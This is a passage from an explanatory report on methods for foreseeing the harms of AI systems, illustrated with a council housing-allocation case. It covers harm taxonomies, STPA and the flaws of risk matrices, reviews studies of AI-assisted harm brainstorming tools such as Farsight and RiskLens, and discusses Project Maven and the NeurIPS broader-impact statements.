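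The team made all of this up, and a map of an unfamiliar person, though the most likely to reveal something new, is also the most likely to be wrong. A domestic-violence charity could tell the council in one phone call whether women leave that question blank and how to ask it more safely.

### Harm taxonomies as prompts

A group that has run out of ideas can go through a list of known kinds of harm and check whether each could occur. Tantalaki and colleagues use a taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues (2023), which has five categories. In the housing case they might prompt the following:

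- **Allocative harm**, or losing access to opportunities or essentials: a family misses a flat it should have got.
- **Quality-of-service harm**, where a system works worse for some groups: the online form is harder to complete with a screen reader.
- **Interpersonal harm**, including loss of privacy or control: a letter reveals to a partner that someone has applied to leave.
- **Representational harm**, such as stereotyping: caseworkers start to talk about certain estates as "low-need".
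- **Social system harm**, which affects society at large: the scores deepen segregation between neighbourhoods.

The first item is obvious, but a team that had thought only about who gets a flat might have missed the letter. Govers and colleagues built software that used a different taxonomy in a similar way, to cover categories that a team had not yet addressed. It makes sense to bring in the list after the team has come up with its own risks, because a group that starts from the list may just fill in its categories.

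A taxonomy lists harms but not their causes. To connect the two, Tantalaki and colleagues use an ethical matrix, a table with stakeholders in the rows, problems in the system in the columns, and possible harms in the cells. One column might be measurement bias, which comes from poor proxies like the hospital's treatment costs. The council wants to predict need, but its files record past caseworkers' decisions. If those caseworkers believed reports of violence only when there was a police record, the model will learn to discount reports without one. In the applicants' row, the team would write that people who never called the police wait longer.

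Tantalaki and colleagues turn each problem into a vignette, a short hypothetical case about a particular stakeholder, and ask people and a language model which harms the problem could cause. The resulting matrix records what people think is plausible, which isn't the same as what will happen. But a team that has found a harm can use it to look for possible causes.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

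System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more demanding method from safety engineering. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the observation that accidents can happen when no component has failed. One example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft extended its legs, the sensors on them produced false signals, as engineers could have expected. The software's requirements did not cover these signals, so the software treated them as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Similarly, a family in danger could still miss out even if the council's form recorded exactly what people entered, the model calculated every score as specified, and the caseworkers followed their instructions.

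STPA was developed for things like aircraft and power stations, but it doesn't require a physical machine. SAE, an engineering standards body, has an STPA standard that also covers processes made purely of data, such as an online map. Developers can start at the concept stage with one controller, one action it can take and one process it controls, and add detail as the design develops.

The first step is to list the losses that stakeholders would find unacceptable. These can include injury and loss of privacy, and *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, adds loss of fairness. Applicants have the most to lose here, but the supplier's customer is the council. It would therefore be a mistake to let management, regulations or customers define the losses, as Leveson and Thomas allow. Rismani and colleagues instead identify losses using Value Sensitive Design, harm taxonomies and participatory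 research.

The next step is to identify the hazards, which in STPA are system states that lead to a loss in the worst conditions and that the designers have some control over. Here, the hazard is that the system ranks a household in urgent need below households that could safely wait. A violent partner is not a hazard in this sense, because the council's software can't do anything about him. The hazard leads to two constraints. The system must not rank urgent cases below less urgent ones, and if it does, the council must notice and correct the mistake before the household comes to harm.

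The team then draws the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Managers set rules for caseworkers, caseworkers offer flats to applicants, and the supplier updates the model. Applicants send back forms, replies and complaints. From the diagram, the team sees that an arrow is missing, because nobody tells the council what happened to people who didn't get an offer.

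The model's place in the diagram depends on how the council uses it. Rismani and colleagues studied a Dutch system that warns doctors about possible sepsis in premature babies. The system was meant to support doctors' decisions, but they found that it would in effect control the doctors if a hospital made its use mandatory. The council's model would similarly become a controller if managers required caseworkers to follow its ranking.

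The third step is to go through each action a controller can take and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities, which for housing offers could look like this:

- Nobody takes the action: the caseworker makes no offer to an applicant in danger, because a missing answer has lowered her score.
- Someone takes it when they shouldn't: the caseworker offers her a flat on the street where her former partner lives.
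- The timing is wrong: the offer comes after the family has lost its hostel place.
- The action ends too soon or goes on too long: the council keeps an offer open for only two days, and an applicant without a phone sees the letter on the third.

The last step is to explain why each unsafe action might happen. The caseworker may misunderstand the situation, believing that a low score means low need. The procedure may be wrong, for instance if it forbids offers outside the top ten. The decision may be right but carried out badly, as when the offer goes to an old address. Rismani and colleagues add that retraining, updates or wider use can change what a system does faster than its safeguards change, a cause they consider specific to AI. For example, a year after the council checked the model, a supplier's update could alter how it treats blank answers.

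### From hazard to mitigation

The worry that "the system might reject the wrong people" can now be expanded into a full chain of events. Here, "reject" means that a low score keeps an applicant from getting an offer they should have had. Each link in the chain suggests its own mitigation.

| Link in the chain | What goes wrong | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Form | An applicant in danger leaves the question about violence blank | Add "I would rather not say here" and offer a safe way to talk |
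| Score | The software treats a blank as "no" and ranks her too low (the hazard) | Give no score when a key answer is missing, and send the file to a caseworker |
| Decision | The caseworker takes the low score to mean low need and makes no offer | Show which answers are missing, and allow offers outside the top ten |
| Feedback | The council never finds out | Have caseworkers re-read a random sample of low-scoring files each month |
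| Harm | She and her children spend another 180 days in a dangerous home | Offer emergency accommodation and an urgent review |

The mitigation for the score is probably the best one, since it removes this cause of the hazard and doesn't rely on a busy caseworker noticing something. But if a third of applicants leave something blank, caseworkers will be reading a third of the files by hand again. The mitigation also doesn't help an applicant who answers "no" because she is afraid, so the council still needs the monthly sample.

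### Likelihood, severity and the risk matrix

These methods can easily produce fifty risks, and a team can't work on all of them at once. STPA doesn't rank them by probability, because it is a worst-case method. Teams usually rate each risk for likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, and multiply the two. A risk matrix shows these ratings on a grid, usually with red, yellow and green squares.

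At this stage the likelihood score is mostly a judgement. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), assessors assign it from available evidence, expert judgement and experience, without a statistical model. The council could get some evidence from its old files. If two experienced caseworkers re-read 200 past applications and agreed that 4 of the applicants should have had an offer and didn't, that would suggest a probability of about 0.02. This figure would describe the old process, and the new system could do better or worse.

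A technical fault that delays an application by one day is a much milder problem than wrongful rejection. The council expects 1,000 applicants. On its scale, a likelihood under 5 per cent scores 1 and a likelihood of 50 per cent or above scores 5. A day's delay scores 1 for severity, and a loss of several months scores 4.

| | One-day delay | Wrongful rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for each applicant | 0.5 | 0.02 |
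| Days lost if it happens | 1 | 180 |
| Expected loss for 1,000 applicants | 0.5 × 1 × 1,000 = 500 person-days | 0.02 × 180 × 1,000 = 3,600 person-days |
| Likelihood score × severity score | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

The expected loss from wrongful rejection is more than seven times that from the delay, but the scores rank the delay higher. A team working down the list would therefore fix the technical fault first.

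The order reverses because the scores shrink differences in severity much more than differences in likelihood. The delay is 25 times as likely as the rejection, but its likelihood score is only 5 times as high. The rejection loses 180 times as many days as the delay, but its severity score is only 4 times as high.

Krisper explains that these scales are ordinal, like school grades. They rank things without measuring how far apart they are, so multiplying their values has no defined meaning. Writing "high" as 3 and "moderate" as 2 makes their product, 6, look like a measurement. In Krisper's example, a car leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On four-point scales the car scores 6 and the plane 4, even though the plane leaks more oil. Krisper puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, half the plane's 200, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres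 a year, which makes the example even stronger than Krisper thought.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that these are not isolated cases. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10 per cent. Where frequent problems tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than random choice. This pattern is common, and the housing example follows it.

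Arbitrary details also affect the result. If the council's estimate for wrongful rejection rose from 4.9 to 5 per cent, the risk's likelihood score would go from 1 to 2 and its total would double. SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, points out that even the direction of the numbering can matter. If one risk scores 3 on both scales and another scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, their totals are 9 and 5, so the first looks worse. If the team reverses both scales so that 1 is the worst score, the totals stay the same, but the second risk now looks worse because a lower total means a worse risk.

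AI companies use scores like these too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's framework, which multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability" to get a number from 1 to 64. The review gave no marks for defining a method of risk modelling, because the framework did not explain where the component scores came from or map out how harms could arise. Including observability is also questionable. The framework gives a lower score to a hazard that is easy to detect, but Krisper objects to a similar method on the grounds that detecting a hazard does not make it less severe. Detection helps only if somebody can then act on it.

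Better scales fix part of the problem. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses likelihood levels that each cover a factor of ten. The delay is at level 8 (1 in 10 up to certainty) and wrongful rejection at level 7 (1 in 100 to 1 in 10). If the council also graded days lost by factors of ten, the delay would be at level 1 (1 to 10 days) and the rejection at level 3 (100 to 1,000 days). Since each level is ten times the one below it, the team should add the levels instead of multiplying them. The delay then scores 9 and the rejection 10, which ranks them correctly. Two risks with identical levels can still differ almost a hundredfold, so if the team already has estimates in days, it should use those instead.

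### What an expected loss leaves out

Even a correct calculation in person-days doesn't show who loses the days. About 500 people lose one day each to the technical fault, while about 20 lose six months each to wrongful rejection. If most of those 20 are women who were afraid to answer one question, the council also has a discrimination problem, which can't be seen from the figure of 3,600 person-days.

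The figure has a stranger problem. When the system wrongly passes over a household, someone else moves into the flat sooner. If the council added up everyone's waiting time, the gains and losses could roughly cancel out, and wrongful rejection would appear harmless. It is harmful because it shifts the waiting onto people in greater danger. A count of days can't capture that unless the team makes a moral judgement that some people's days matter more.

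Some losses also can't be reversed. The council can apologise for a day's delay or find a rejected family a flat later, but it can't undo an injury they suffered while waiting. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, a non-binding method for assessing AI's risks to human rights, therefore considers reversibility alongside scale, scope and probability. Barnett and colleagues keep severity and the number of people affected separate, and give severity almost twice the weight (0.65 against 0.35). They say that analysts could choose other weights, but stating them lets readers see the choice and dispute it.

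Finally, giving a range instead of a single number shows how uncertain an estimate is and whether better data could change a decision. Four mistakes in 200 files are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.8 to 5 per cent. At 180 days each, the expected loss for 1,000 applicants is between about 1,400 and 9,000 person-days, all of which is above the 500 person-days lost to the delay. The delay would be the larger loss only if wrongful rejections were rarer than about 1 in 360. So the team doesn't need a precise estimate to decide which problem to work on first.

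### When a judgement in words is better

Krisper concludes that teams should give up risk matrices and always use real quantities, with ranges for the uncertain ones, but Cox says to use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements behind them. Krisper's advice works well for delays, money and error rates, which people can count, but less well for harms that have no common unit. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues for ranking severity as minor, moderate or severe without assigning distances between the ranks, because the gaps between psychological, financial and physical harm may not be measurable. Barnett and colleagues note that human rights violations are difficult to quantify and that stakeholder groups rate the same risks differently. Averaging their ratings would hide a disagreement that the team needs to know about.

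Rating risks as "high" or "medium" can mislead just as scoring them 4 or 3 can. Some people prefer qualitative rankings because they are simpler, more transparent and need less data, but *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* argues that such rankings can reverse the true order of risks and hide enormous differences between them. A qualitative judgement is worth having when, unlike a one-word rating in a risk matrix, it explains what could happen, to whom, whether anyone could undo it, and what the team doesn't know.

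It is sensible to calculate a risk score when there is something to count and some evidence about how often it happens, and otherwise to explain the judgement in words. For example, the housing system might reveal a woman's new address to the man she left. The council has no data on how often that would happen, so any probability it wrote down would be a guess. But he could kill her, and restricting who can see the address takes little effort, so the council can decide to do that without a score.

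## Which methods help teams foresee more harms?

A team can work through a Futures Wheel, an Empathy Map and a list of known harms without learning how well it foresees harms. Researchers have tried to measure this, mostly by counting and rating the harms people write down. Their studies suggest that people list many more harms when asked to, and that a language model can help a team add to the list, though how much it helps depends on the product.

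A longer list of harms isn't always better. The council's team could add "unfair to single parents", "unfair to pensioners" and "unfair to students" without learning anything new about its system. Teams therefore have to judge the quality of harms separately from their number. A harm is plausible if the system could really cause it, and novel if most people wouldn't have thought of it. A harm can be plausible but hardly novel, such as "applicants dislike the form", or novel but far-fetched. Both qualities are also separate from whether the harm later occurs.

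### Asking about harms directly

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared ordinary product planning with questions taken from three ethical theories. The participants were 71 master's students of information systems. Twelve worked individually on an app that organises bike couriers' food deliveries, 24 worked individually on a smart teddy bear, and 35 worked in 18 teams on a telemedicine service that refers patients to specialists. The averages below are for these 54 individuals and teams.

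The students first had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and drew up a product roadmap, which is a plan of the features a product will gain over time. They looked at new technology, competitors and what users seemed to need. Several weeks later, after another six hours of teaching on the ethical theories, they returned to the same product with new questions:

- **Utilitarianism**, which judges actions by their consequences: what benefits and harms could arise for stakeholders?
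- **Virtue ethics**, which is about character: which virtues or vices could the product encourage in the people it affects?
- **Deontology**, which is about duties: which of your own principles could the product undermine, and which should it support?

For the housing system, the utilitarian question might lead a team to consider families who wait too long. The question about virtues might bring up caseworkers who lose patience with anyone whose story doesn't fit the form, and the question about duties might bring up the principle that a person should always be accountable for a decision about someone's home.

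Bednar and Spiekermann counted an idea only the first time a student or team had it, so the second column leaves out anything already in the roadmap.

| Average per student or team | Roadmap | Ethical questions (new ideas only) |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse effects | 0 | 10.02 |
| Stakeholder groups | 2.33 | 4.94 |
| Ideas related to a value | 5.39 | 17.78 |

Not one roadmap contained an adverse effect, which surprised even Bednar and Spiekermann. But the students were asked for harms only in the ethical questions. A roadmap lists things to build, so a student who worried about hackers would have written "encryption", and the researchers would have counted that as a positive idea about security, the most common value in the roadmaps. Some students had probably thought of a risk and written down only the remedy. This is still a problem for a company, because people who read the roadmap later won't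 see which harm a feature should prevent, and may cut the feature to save money.

The order of the tasks is a bigger weakness. All the students made the roadmap first, so by the time they reached the ethical questions they knew the product, had spent weeks with it and had received six more hours of teaching. Leaving out repeated ideas stops the roadmap's ideas from inflating the later count, but it can't remove the advantage of a second look. The researchers acknowledge the fixed order and advise caution about their significance tests. A fairer comparison would give some students a second session without ethical theory and ask them to list everyone the product could hurt.

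Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the theories. There is some evidence that the theories did more than prompt students to list harms. The question about virtues produced 44 of the 47 virtues and vices students found. It led students to ask, for example, whether doctors would become jealous of colleagues whom the telemedicine service ranked higher, or whether a child who always had a digital companion would be less brave without it. People who are simply told to list harms might not think of such questions.

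The ethical questions also led to less common ideas. Bednar and Spiekermann measured originality as 1 minus the average share of participants who had the same idea. If a student had three ideas, shared by 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the group, the student scored 1 − (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.5. The average was 0.30 for the roadmaps and 0.60 for the ethical questions. Virtue ethics (0.67) and deontology (0.69) scored higher than utilitarianism (0.54), although utilitarianism produced the most ideas. Students also always answered the utilitarian questions first, so they had fewer new ideas left to find when they reached the other two.

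All three theories were poor at helping the students foresee environmental harm. Environmental values made up only 1.1 per cent of the value ideas from the ethical questions and none of those from the roadmaps. The only environmental value raised was a benefit, a greener city with bike couriers. The students missed the electronic waste from smart teddy bears and the emissions from the AI features they had proposed. The researchers don't know whether their instructions or the theories caused this. Either way, all the questions were about people, so a team that cares about environmental harm should ask about it separately.

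### Tools that generate or retrieve harms

AI tools suggest harms in two ways. Some tools use a language model to generate possible harms from a description of the system. The generated harms can cover a product unlike any before it, but they may be unrealistic. Other tools retrieve records of past incidents involving similar systems. Those incidents actually happened, but the records include only what somebody noticed and reported.

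AHA!, a tool from 2023, generated examples of harm for particular stakeholders, and its developers evaluated it by interviewing researchers in responsible AI. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) built on this work with a tool for people who create applications by writing prompts for a language model. Farsight compares a prompt with reports in the AI Incident Database and shows news articles about the most similar incidents. A language model also proposes ways people might use the application, whom each use could affect and how it could harm them. The user can edit these suggestions or add to them.

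Ten Google employees helped design Farsight. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms when writing prompts, but none of the six without it did. Wang and colleagues then tested the tool with 42 people and found that they were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. They also thought more about end users and about harms beyond the immediate ones. This suggests that the users had learned something, which is more encouraging than a long list of harms from the tool would be.

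Retrieval works only if the tool finds relevant incidents, and similar wording is a poor guide to relevance. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) gives the example of an email marketing product. A search by text similarity returned a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge to a user. The paper's tool, also called RiskLens, returned a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, which someone could also do with the product.

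RiskLens draws on 2,034 incidents. The language model GPT-4o sorts each product and incident by eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The tool then calculates a relevance score:

score = σ(b + β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident match on that feature and 0 if they don't, and s is the similarity of their descriptions. The β weights and the constant b come from training, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A match in technology had the largest weight (1.178), and a match in how people interact with the system, such as by text or voice, had the smallest of the eight (0.489).

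Tang and colleagues tested the ranking on 50 products by comparing RiskLens's top five incidents with those from a text-similarity search. GPT-4o judged the RiskLens incident more relevant in 212 of 246 pairs (86.2 per cent), and in 85.3 per cent of pairs for 150 newer products. These results probably overstate RiskLens's advantage, because GPT-4o had also produced the relevance ratings that RiskLens was trained on. One of the researchers rated 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of them. This gives the results some support, but independent raters would be more convincing.

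Twenty-one people with AI experience also used RiskLens to assess a product. Afterwards they rated their own risk assessment plans higher on all eleven measures, including completeness and clarity. But there was no control group, and, like the students with the ethical questions, they were doing the same task a second time. More informatively, they complained that the tool ignored vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and differences between countries' laws. The researchers added 13 features in response, and the new version beat the text search in 91.4 per cent of pairs. They had also changed the judging criteria to reflect the same complaints, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 86.2 per cent.

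This kind of search can rank incidents from a similar setting above incidents that failed in a similar way. In the new version, a match in deployment setting, such as both systems being web applications, has a weight of 0.839. That is more than twice the weight of a match in failure mechanism, meaning how things went wrong, which is 0.356. For the council, the Austrian employment scheme is a useful warning because of how it went wrong, even though it had nothing to do with housing. A team that uses such a tool should therefore also search by cause.

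Tantalaki and colleagues tried to connect causes with harms more directly. They used short scenarios in which systems for medical diagnosis or hiring had faults such as unrepresentative data or a model too simple for its task. For each scenario they saw, 251 students and ChatGPT-4 picked up to two harms from a list. The most common answer for patients was damage to health and well-being, which 47 to 80 per cent chose, depending on the fault. For job applicants, it was usually the loss of an opportunity.

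A team could have guessed both answers without the exercise. The method would be more useful if different faults led to different harms, because the team could then work back from a harm to its source, but the evidence that they do is weak. Of the eight combinations of field and stakeholder, only one (groups of patients) showed a difference in harms between faults at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Four more did at 10 per cent. Each scenario had only about 16 answers, so the study could easily have missed real differences. Participants also chose harms from a list, so they couldn't add their own, and the list left out harms to society at large.

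### Teams with and without AI help

These studies mostly tested individuals, but companies usually assess products in teams. Govers and colleagues compared teams with and without AI help in ten workshops with 54 participants. Six teams assessed a chatbot companion, and four assessed a system that monitors kidney patients and allocates transplants. Half the teams for each product had a tool running on GPT-4.1 that could, on request, give a hint, suggest a new risk, group their ideas, or find related incidents.

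The teams listed benefits, risks and mitigations. Five raters, from a pool of 90 people who worked in law or AI engineering, then scored each item. The table gives the results for risks only.

| Risks | Chatbot, no AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidneys, no AI | Kidneys, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number listed | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.70 |
| Probability (1–7) | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.99 | 4.88 |
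| Severity (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.56 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
| Specific to this use (1–3) | 1.87 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.96 |
| Novelty (1–3) | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.80 |

For the chatbot, raters found the AI-assisted teams' risks more plausible, probable and severe, but no more novel. The differences were statistically significant but modest, about 0.3 points out of 5 for plausibility and severity. For kidney allocation, the AI-assisted teams' risks were significantly more specific to the product, but the risks did not differ significantly on any other measure.

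Govers and colleagues report that the chatbot teams with AI produced 48 per cent more items, but these include benefits and mitigations as well as risks. Benefits more than doubled, from 29 to 68, while risks rose by only 20 per cent. In the kidney workshops, the counts add up to 41 per cent more items with AI, though the paper's text gives 22 per cent, which matches the increase in benefits alone. Risks there rose by about 10 per cent, while mitigations doubled from 29 to 59 and raters thought them slightly more effective. So AI helped these teams think of benefits and mitigations more than it helped them foresee harms.

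The chatbot comparison had only three teams on each side, and the kidney comparison had two. The raters scored hundreds of items, but items from the same team aren't independent, so one unusually good team could account for much of a difference. The researchers suggest that AI works best when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions, and more people understand chatbots than transplant allocation. That explanation is reasonable, but GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and newer models are much stronger, so the kidney result may already be out of date.

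AI also changed how participants felt. In the chatbot workshops, participants who had used AI were more confident that they could carry out a risk assessment (3.80 against 3.03 out of 5), less anxious (1.77 against 2.47), and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend (2.74 against 1.97). The researchers count these changes as improvements, and they may be if the participants had good reason to think their mitigations would work. But nobody had built or tested the mitigations, and a list of risks can reassure people without making a product safer.

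The workshops also provide some evidence about the brainstorming methods, though again from only a few teams each. For the chatbot, raters found risks from Empathy Mapping the most plausible (4.03), ahead of those from free brainstorming (3.72) and all three rings of the Futures Wheel. For kidney allocation, risks in the wheel's first ring seemed much more severe than those from Empathy Mapping (3.95 against 3.30). Neither Empathy Mapping nor the Futures Wheel was consistently better, so a team with time for both should probably use both.

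Plausibility ratings fell with each ring of the wheel, from 3.69 to 3.55 to 3.32 for the chatbot, and from 3.79 to 3.68 to 2.72 for the kidney case. This makes sense because a third-ring consequence happens only if the two before it do. But raters can judge only what seems likely at the time, and a panel in 1908 would probably have given air pollution from cars a low score. So a low score is a reason to look for more evidence, but not to delete a serious risk.

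### When to bring in the AI

Govers and colleagues first tried a version of their tool that posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes. Participants in the trial workshops found it intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The later version posted ideas only when someone asked. Drawing on both versions, the researchers recommend that people lead the early stage of coming up with risks. If the team gets stuck, the AI should offer a hint instead of a finished answer. For the council, the hint "people without a phone" might be enough to start a useful discussion.

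Once the team has its own list of risks, the AI can do more of the work by grouping similar risks, pointing out duplicates, correcting mistakes, finding real incidents and, towards the end, suggesting mitigations. Participants were happiest to hand over tedious jobs, such as taking and sorting notes. They also turned to the tool when time was running out, and one said that the team then became "less critical of what the tool said". Teams should therefore leave time to check the AI's last suggestions.

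### Checking predictions against what happened

None of these five studies tested whether the harms people foresaw later occurred. Tang and colleagues came closest with their test on newer products, but GPT-4o judged only whether a past incident looked relevant to a new product, and nobody followed the products to see whether they caused similar harm.

Bednar and Spiekermann could have done this. They modelled their courier app on Foodora, a delivery company that was later in the news for its tough policies and low hourly pay. They mention the criticism but don't score the students' lists against it. It would be interesting to know how many students listed low pay, and whether they did so in the ethical answers.

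A proper check would need to measure both the share of actual harms that the team foresaw and the share of its predictions that came true. Suppose the council's team lists 40 harms, and an evaluation two years later finds that the system has caused 10, of which 6 were on the list. The team foresaw 60 per cent of the harms, and 15 per cent of its predictions came true. Both figures are needed because a team could score well on the first by listing everything it could think of, and on the second by listing only obvious harms.

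Even these figures would be hard to interpret. If the council foresees that frightened applicants will leave a question blank and redesigns the form, the harm may never happen, and the prediction will be counted as a mistake. Some harms will also go unnoticed. And somebody has to decide whether the prediction "unfair to disabled people" counts as foreseeing that the form doesn't work with a screen reader.

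Researchers can avoid the first problem by having a separate group make predictions without showing the predictions to the developers. That is acceptable in a study of minor harms, but it would be wrong to hide a warning that someone could get hurt. Researchers could instead give teams the original plans for an older system whose harms are now known. This works for people who haven't heard of the system, but a language model's training data may include information about it. To test fairly whether AI helps, researchers would need harms that became known after the model's training data ends.

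Until someone does this, a longer and more plausible list is still worth having, because an extra item takes little time to read and may be a serious harm the team would otherwise have missed. But a team can't learn from these studies what proportion of the real harms it has found, so a long list doesn't mean it can stop looking.

### Does AI narrow a team's thinking?

If a model offers a good answer early, people may stop looking for others. Some workshop participants worried about this. One said the tool "can influence us" and that the team might have had different ideas without it. Another thought the tool was teaching people not to think.

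The ratings don't show that this happened. Risks from AI-assisted teams were about as novel as those from other teams, and less than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. But Govers and colleagues noticed that the AI's risks were mostly about what the model itself could do wrong, while people came up with more risks that affected whole systems or developed over a long time. A list written entirely by the AI would probably have included fewer of these broader or slower risks.

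Ten teams that consult the same model could each write a respectable list of harms and all overlook the same one. An average novelty score can also miss this problem. To detect it, researchers could apply Bednar and Spiekermann's originality measure to whole teams and check whether a larger share of teams list the same risks when they use AI.

The Farsight results suggest that a tool can widen a team's view instead of narrowing it. The workshop tool had instructions to look for gaps in areas such as privacy, hacking and environmental impacts. A hint about environmental impacts might have helped the students who forgot about electronic waste, though a printed checklist could have done the same.

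### Can AI stand in for the people affected?

No study here compares harms suggested by AI with harms that affected people describe themselves, so none supports replacing consultation. Some of the tools make it tempting to skip consultation, however. Govers and colleagues' tool can fill in an Empathy Map for an imaginary person. The council's team could use it to produce a convincing account of the woman who leaves the question about violence blank, without speaking to anyone who has been in that position. The resulting map would have the same weakness as one the team made up, but it might look more authoritative.

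Tantalaki and colleagues had students and ChatGPT-4 answer on behalf of patients, job applicants, developers and institutions. The researchers combined the answers, so their results don't show where the model disagreed with the students. The students could draw on their own experience as patients or applicants, but the researchers acknowledge that this is no substitute for direct knowledge. They want future studies to recruit people who have these roles.

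The RiskLens study gives a small indication of what consultation can add. Its participants were mostly graduate students and researchers, not people harmed by the products, and they spent less than two hours with the tool. Even so, they noticed enough missing considerations that Tang and colleagues added 13 features. One records which vulnerable groups a product affects, and GPT-4o now fills it in. If GPT-4o leaves out a group, the tool won't match the product with incidents that harmed that group, and the user may not notice.

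AI could still help a team prepare for a consultation. The council might ask a model for twenty reasons someone would leave the question about violence blank, then take the list to the domestic-violence charity. The charity's staff could say which reasons they have come across, which are wrong and which are missing.

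## What can be assessed when the eventual use is unknown?

The council knows what its software is for, so its team can list the applicants and ask what a wrong score would do to them. Researchers who find a better way to recognise objects in images can't make such a list. A shop could use their method to count stock, a hospital to find tumours and an army to find targets, and many later uses will depend on products nobody has thought of yet. Developers of general-purpose models have the same problem. Neither group can name everyone its work will affect or every harm it could do, so both have to work out what they can still usefully assess.

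### Computer vision and Project Maven

Computer vision is the part of AI that extracts information from images and video. Much of the research concerns general tasks, such as drawing a box around each object in a picture and naming it. With different training images, a program that does this for cars in a supermarket car park can do it for lorries filmed from a drone.

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to do roughly that. At first, it used machine learning to identify objects and patterns in drone video, according to WTOP News' *America 250* (2026). Google was a contractor. When its role became public in 2018, thousands of its employees signed a protest letter, and the company decided not to renew the contract.

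Maven continued without Google. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) describes the current version, made by Palantir, which combines many kinds of intelligence and speeds up targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the conflict with Iran. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" other military data systems.

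Scientists improving object recognition in 2012 could have guessed that armies would want it, but not which army would use it, in which war, or how far commanders would rely on it. Google's managers knew much more in 2017, because they had a customer, a type of footage and a rough purpose. They could have listed military analysts as direct stakeholders and people living under the drones as indirect ones. They couldn't have foreseen what Maven would become by 2026, but they knew enough to decide whether to take part.

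Other cases fall in between. A laboratory that films towns from the air and labels every person and vehicle may have no customer, but it has made tracking people much easier. How much a team can assess when the eventual use is unknown therefore depends on the choice it faces.

Refusing to take part is a limited safeguard, because another company may do the work and the company that refused may later reverse its decision. In May 2026 the US government named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified military networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. Collins (2026) reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned over the company's new Pentagon contracts.

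### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, began requiring a "broader impact" statement in every paper. Authors had to discuss possible good and bad consequences for society, but could write "not applicable" if the work was very theoretical or had no foreseeable application. Separately, reviewers could flag a paper for a team of ethics experts to examine.

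*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. The shortest had two, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, had 4,337. Researchers opted out in about 10 per cent of papers overall, 25 per cent of those on theory and only 2 per cent of those on applications.

Statements in the 96 computer-vision papers averaged 166 words, while those in papers on language averaged 223, even excluding the GPT-3 paper. Across all the statements, the word "medical" appeared 238 times and "surveillance" 79 times. Word counts are a crude measure, but these suggest that authors thought of medical uses more readily than surveillance.

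Most authors also put little time into the task. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the great majority finished their statement in under two hours, and almost half in under one. Only 16 per cent asked anyone outside for help. Authors may have misunderstood the statement's purpose, because research funders had long asked about "broader impacts". Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that the funders' wording tends to focus on public benefit. Researchers who have learned to promote their projects under that heading have little reason to list harms there.

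In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) found that 24 per cent of a sample of 300 statements mentioned bias, 10 per cent environmental effects and 6 per cent effects on labour.

NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility, and the checklist is still compulsory. In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to consider negative impacts but doesn't require a separate section on them. On the checklist, authors state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. *ARA* (2026), a paper about using AI to check whether research is reproducible, answers "Yes" with a two-sentence justification. This meets the checklist's requirement, but an author could write a similar answer without learning anything new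 about the work.

Other conferences have adopted similar policies. CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss ethical consequences, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022). In 2024 the organisers of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, encouraged authors to add an "adverse impact statement", according to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024).

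NeurIPS also refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". This rule would not have stopped the object-recognition research behind Maven, because its primary goal was to recognise objects. Such research would fall under a weaker rule, in which NeurIPS asks authors to consider foreseeable ways their technology could injure or kill people.

### What happens after an ethics flag

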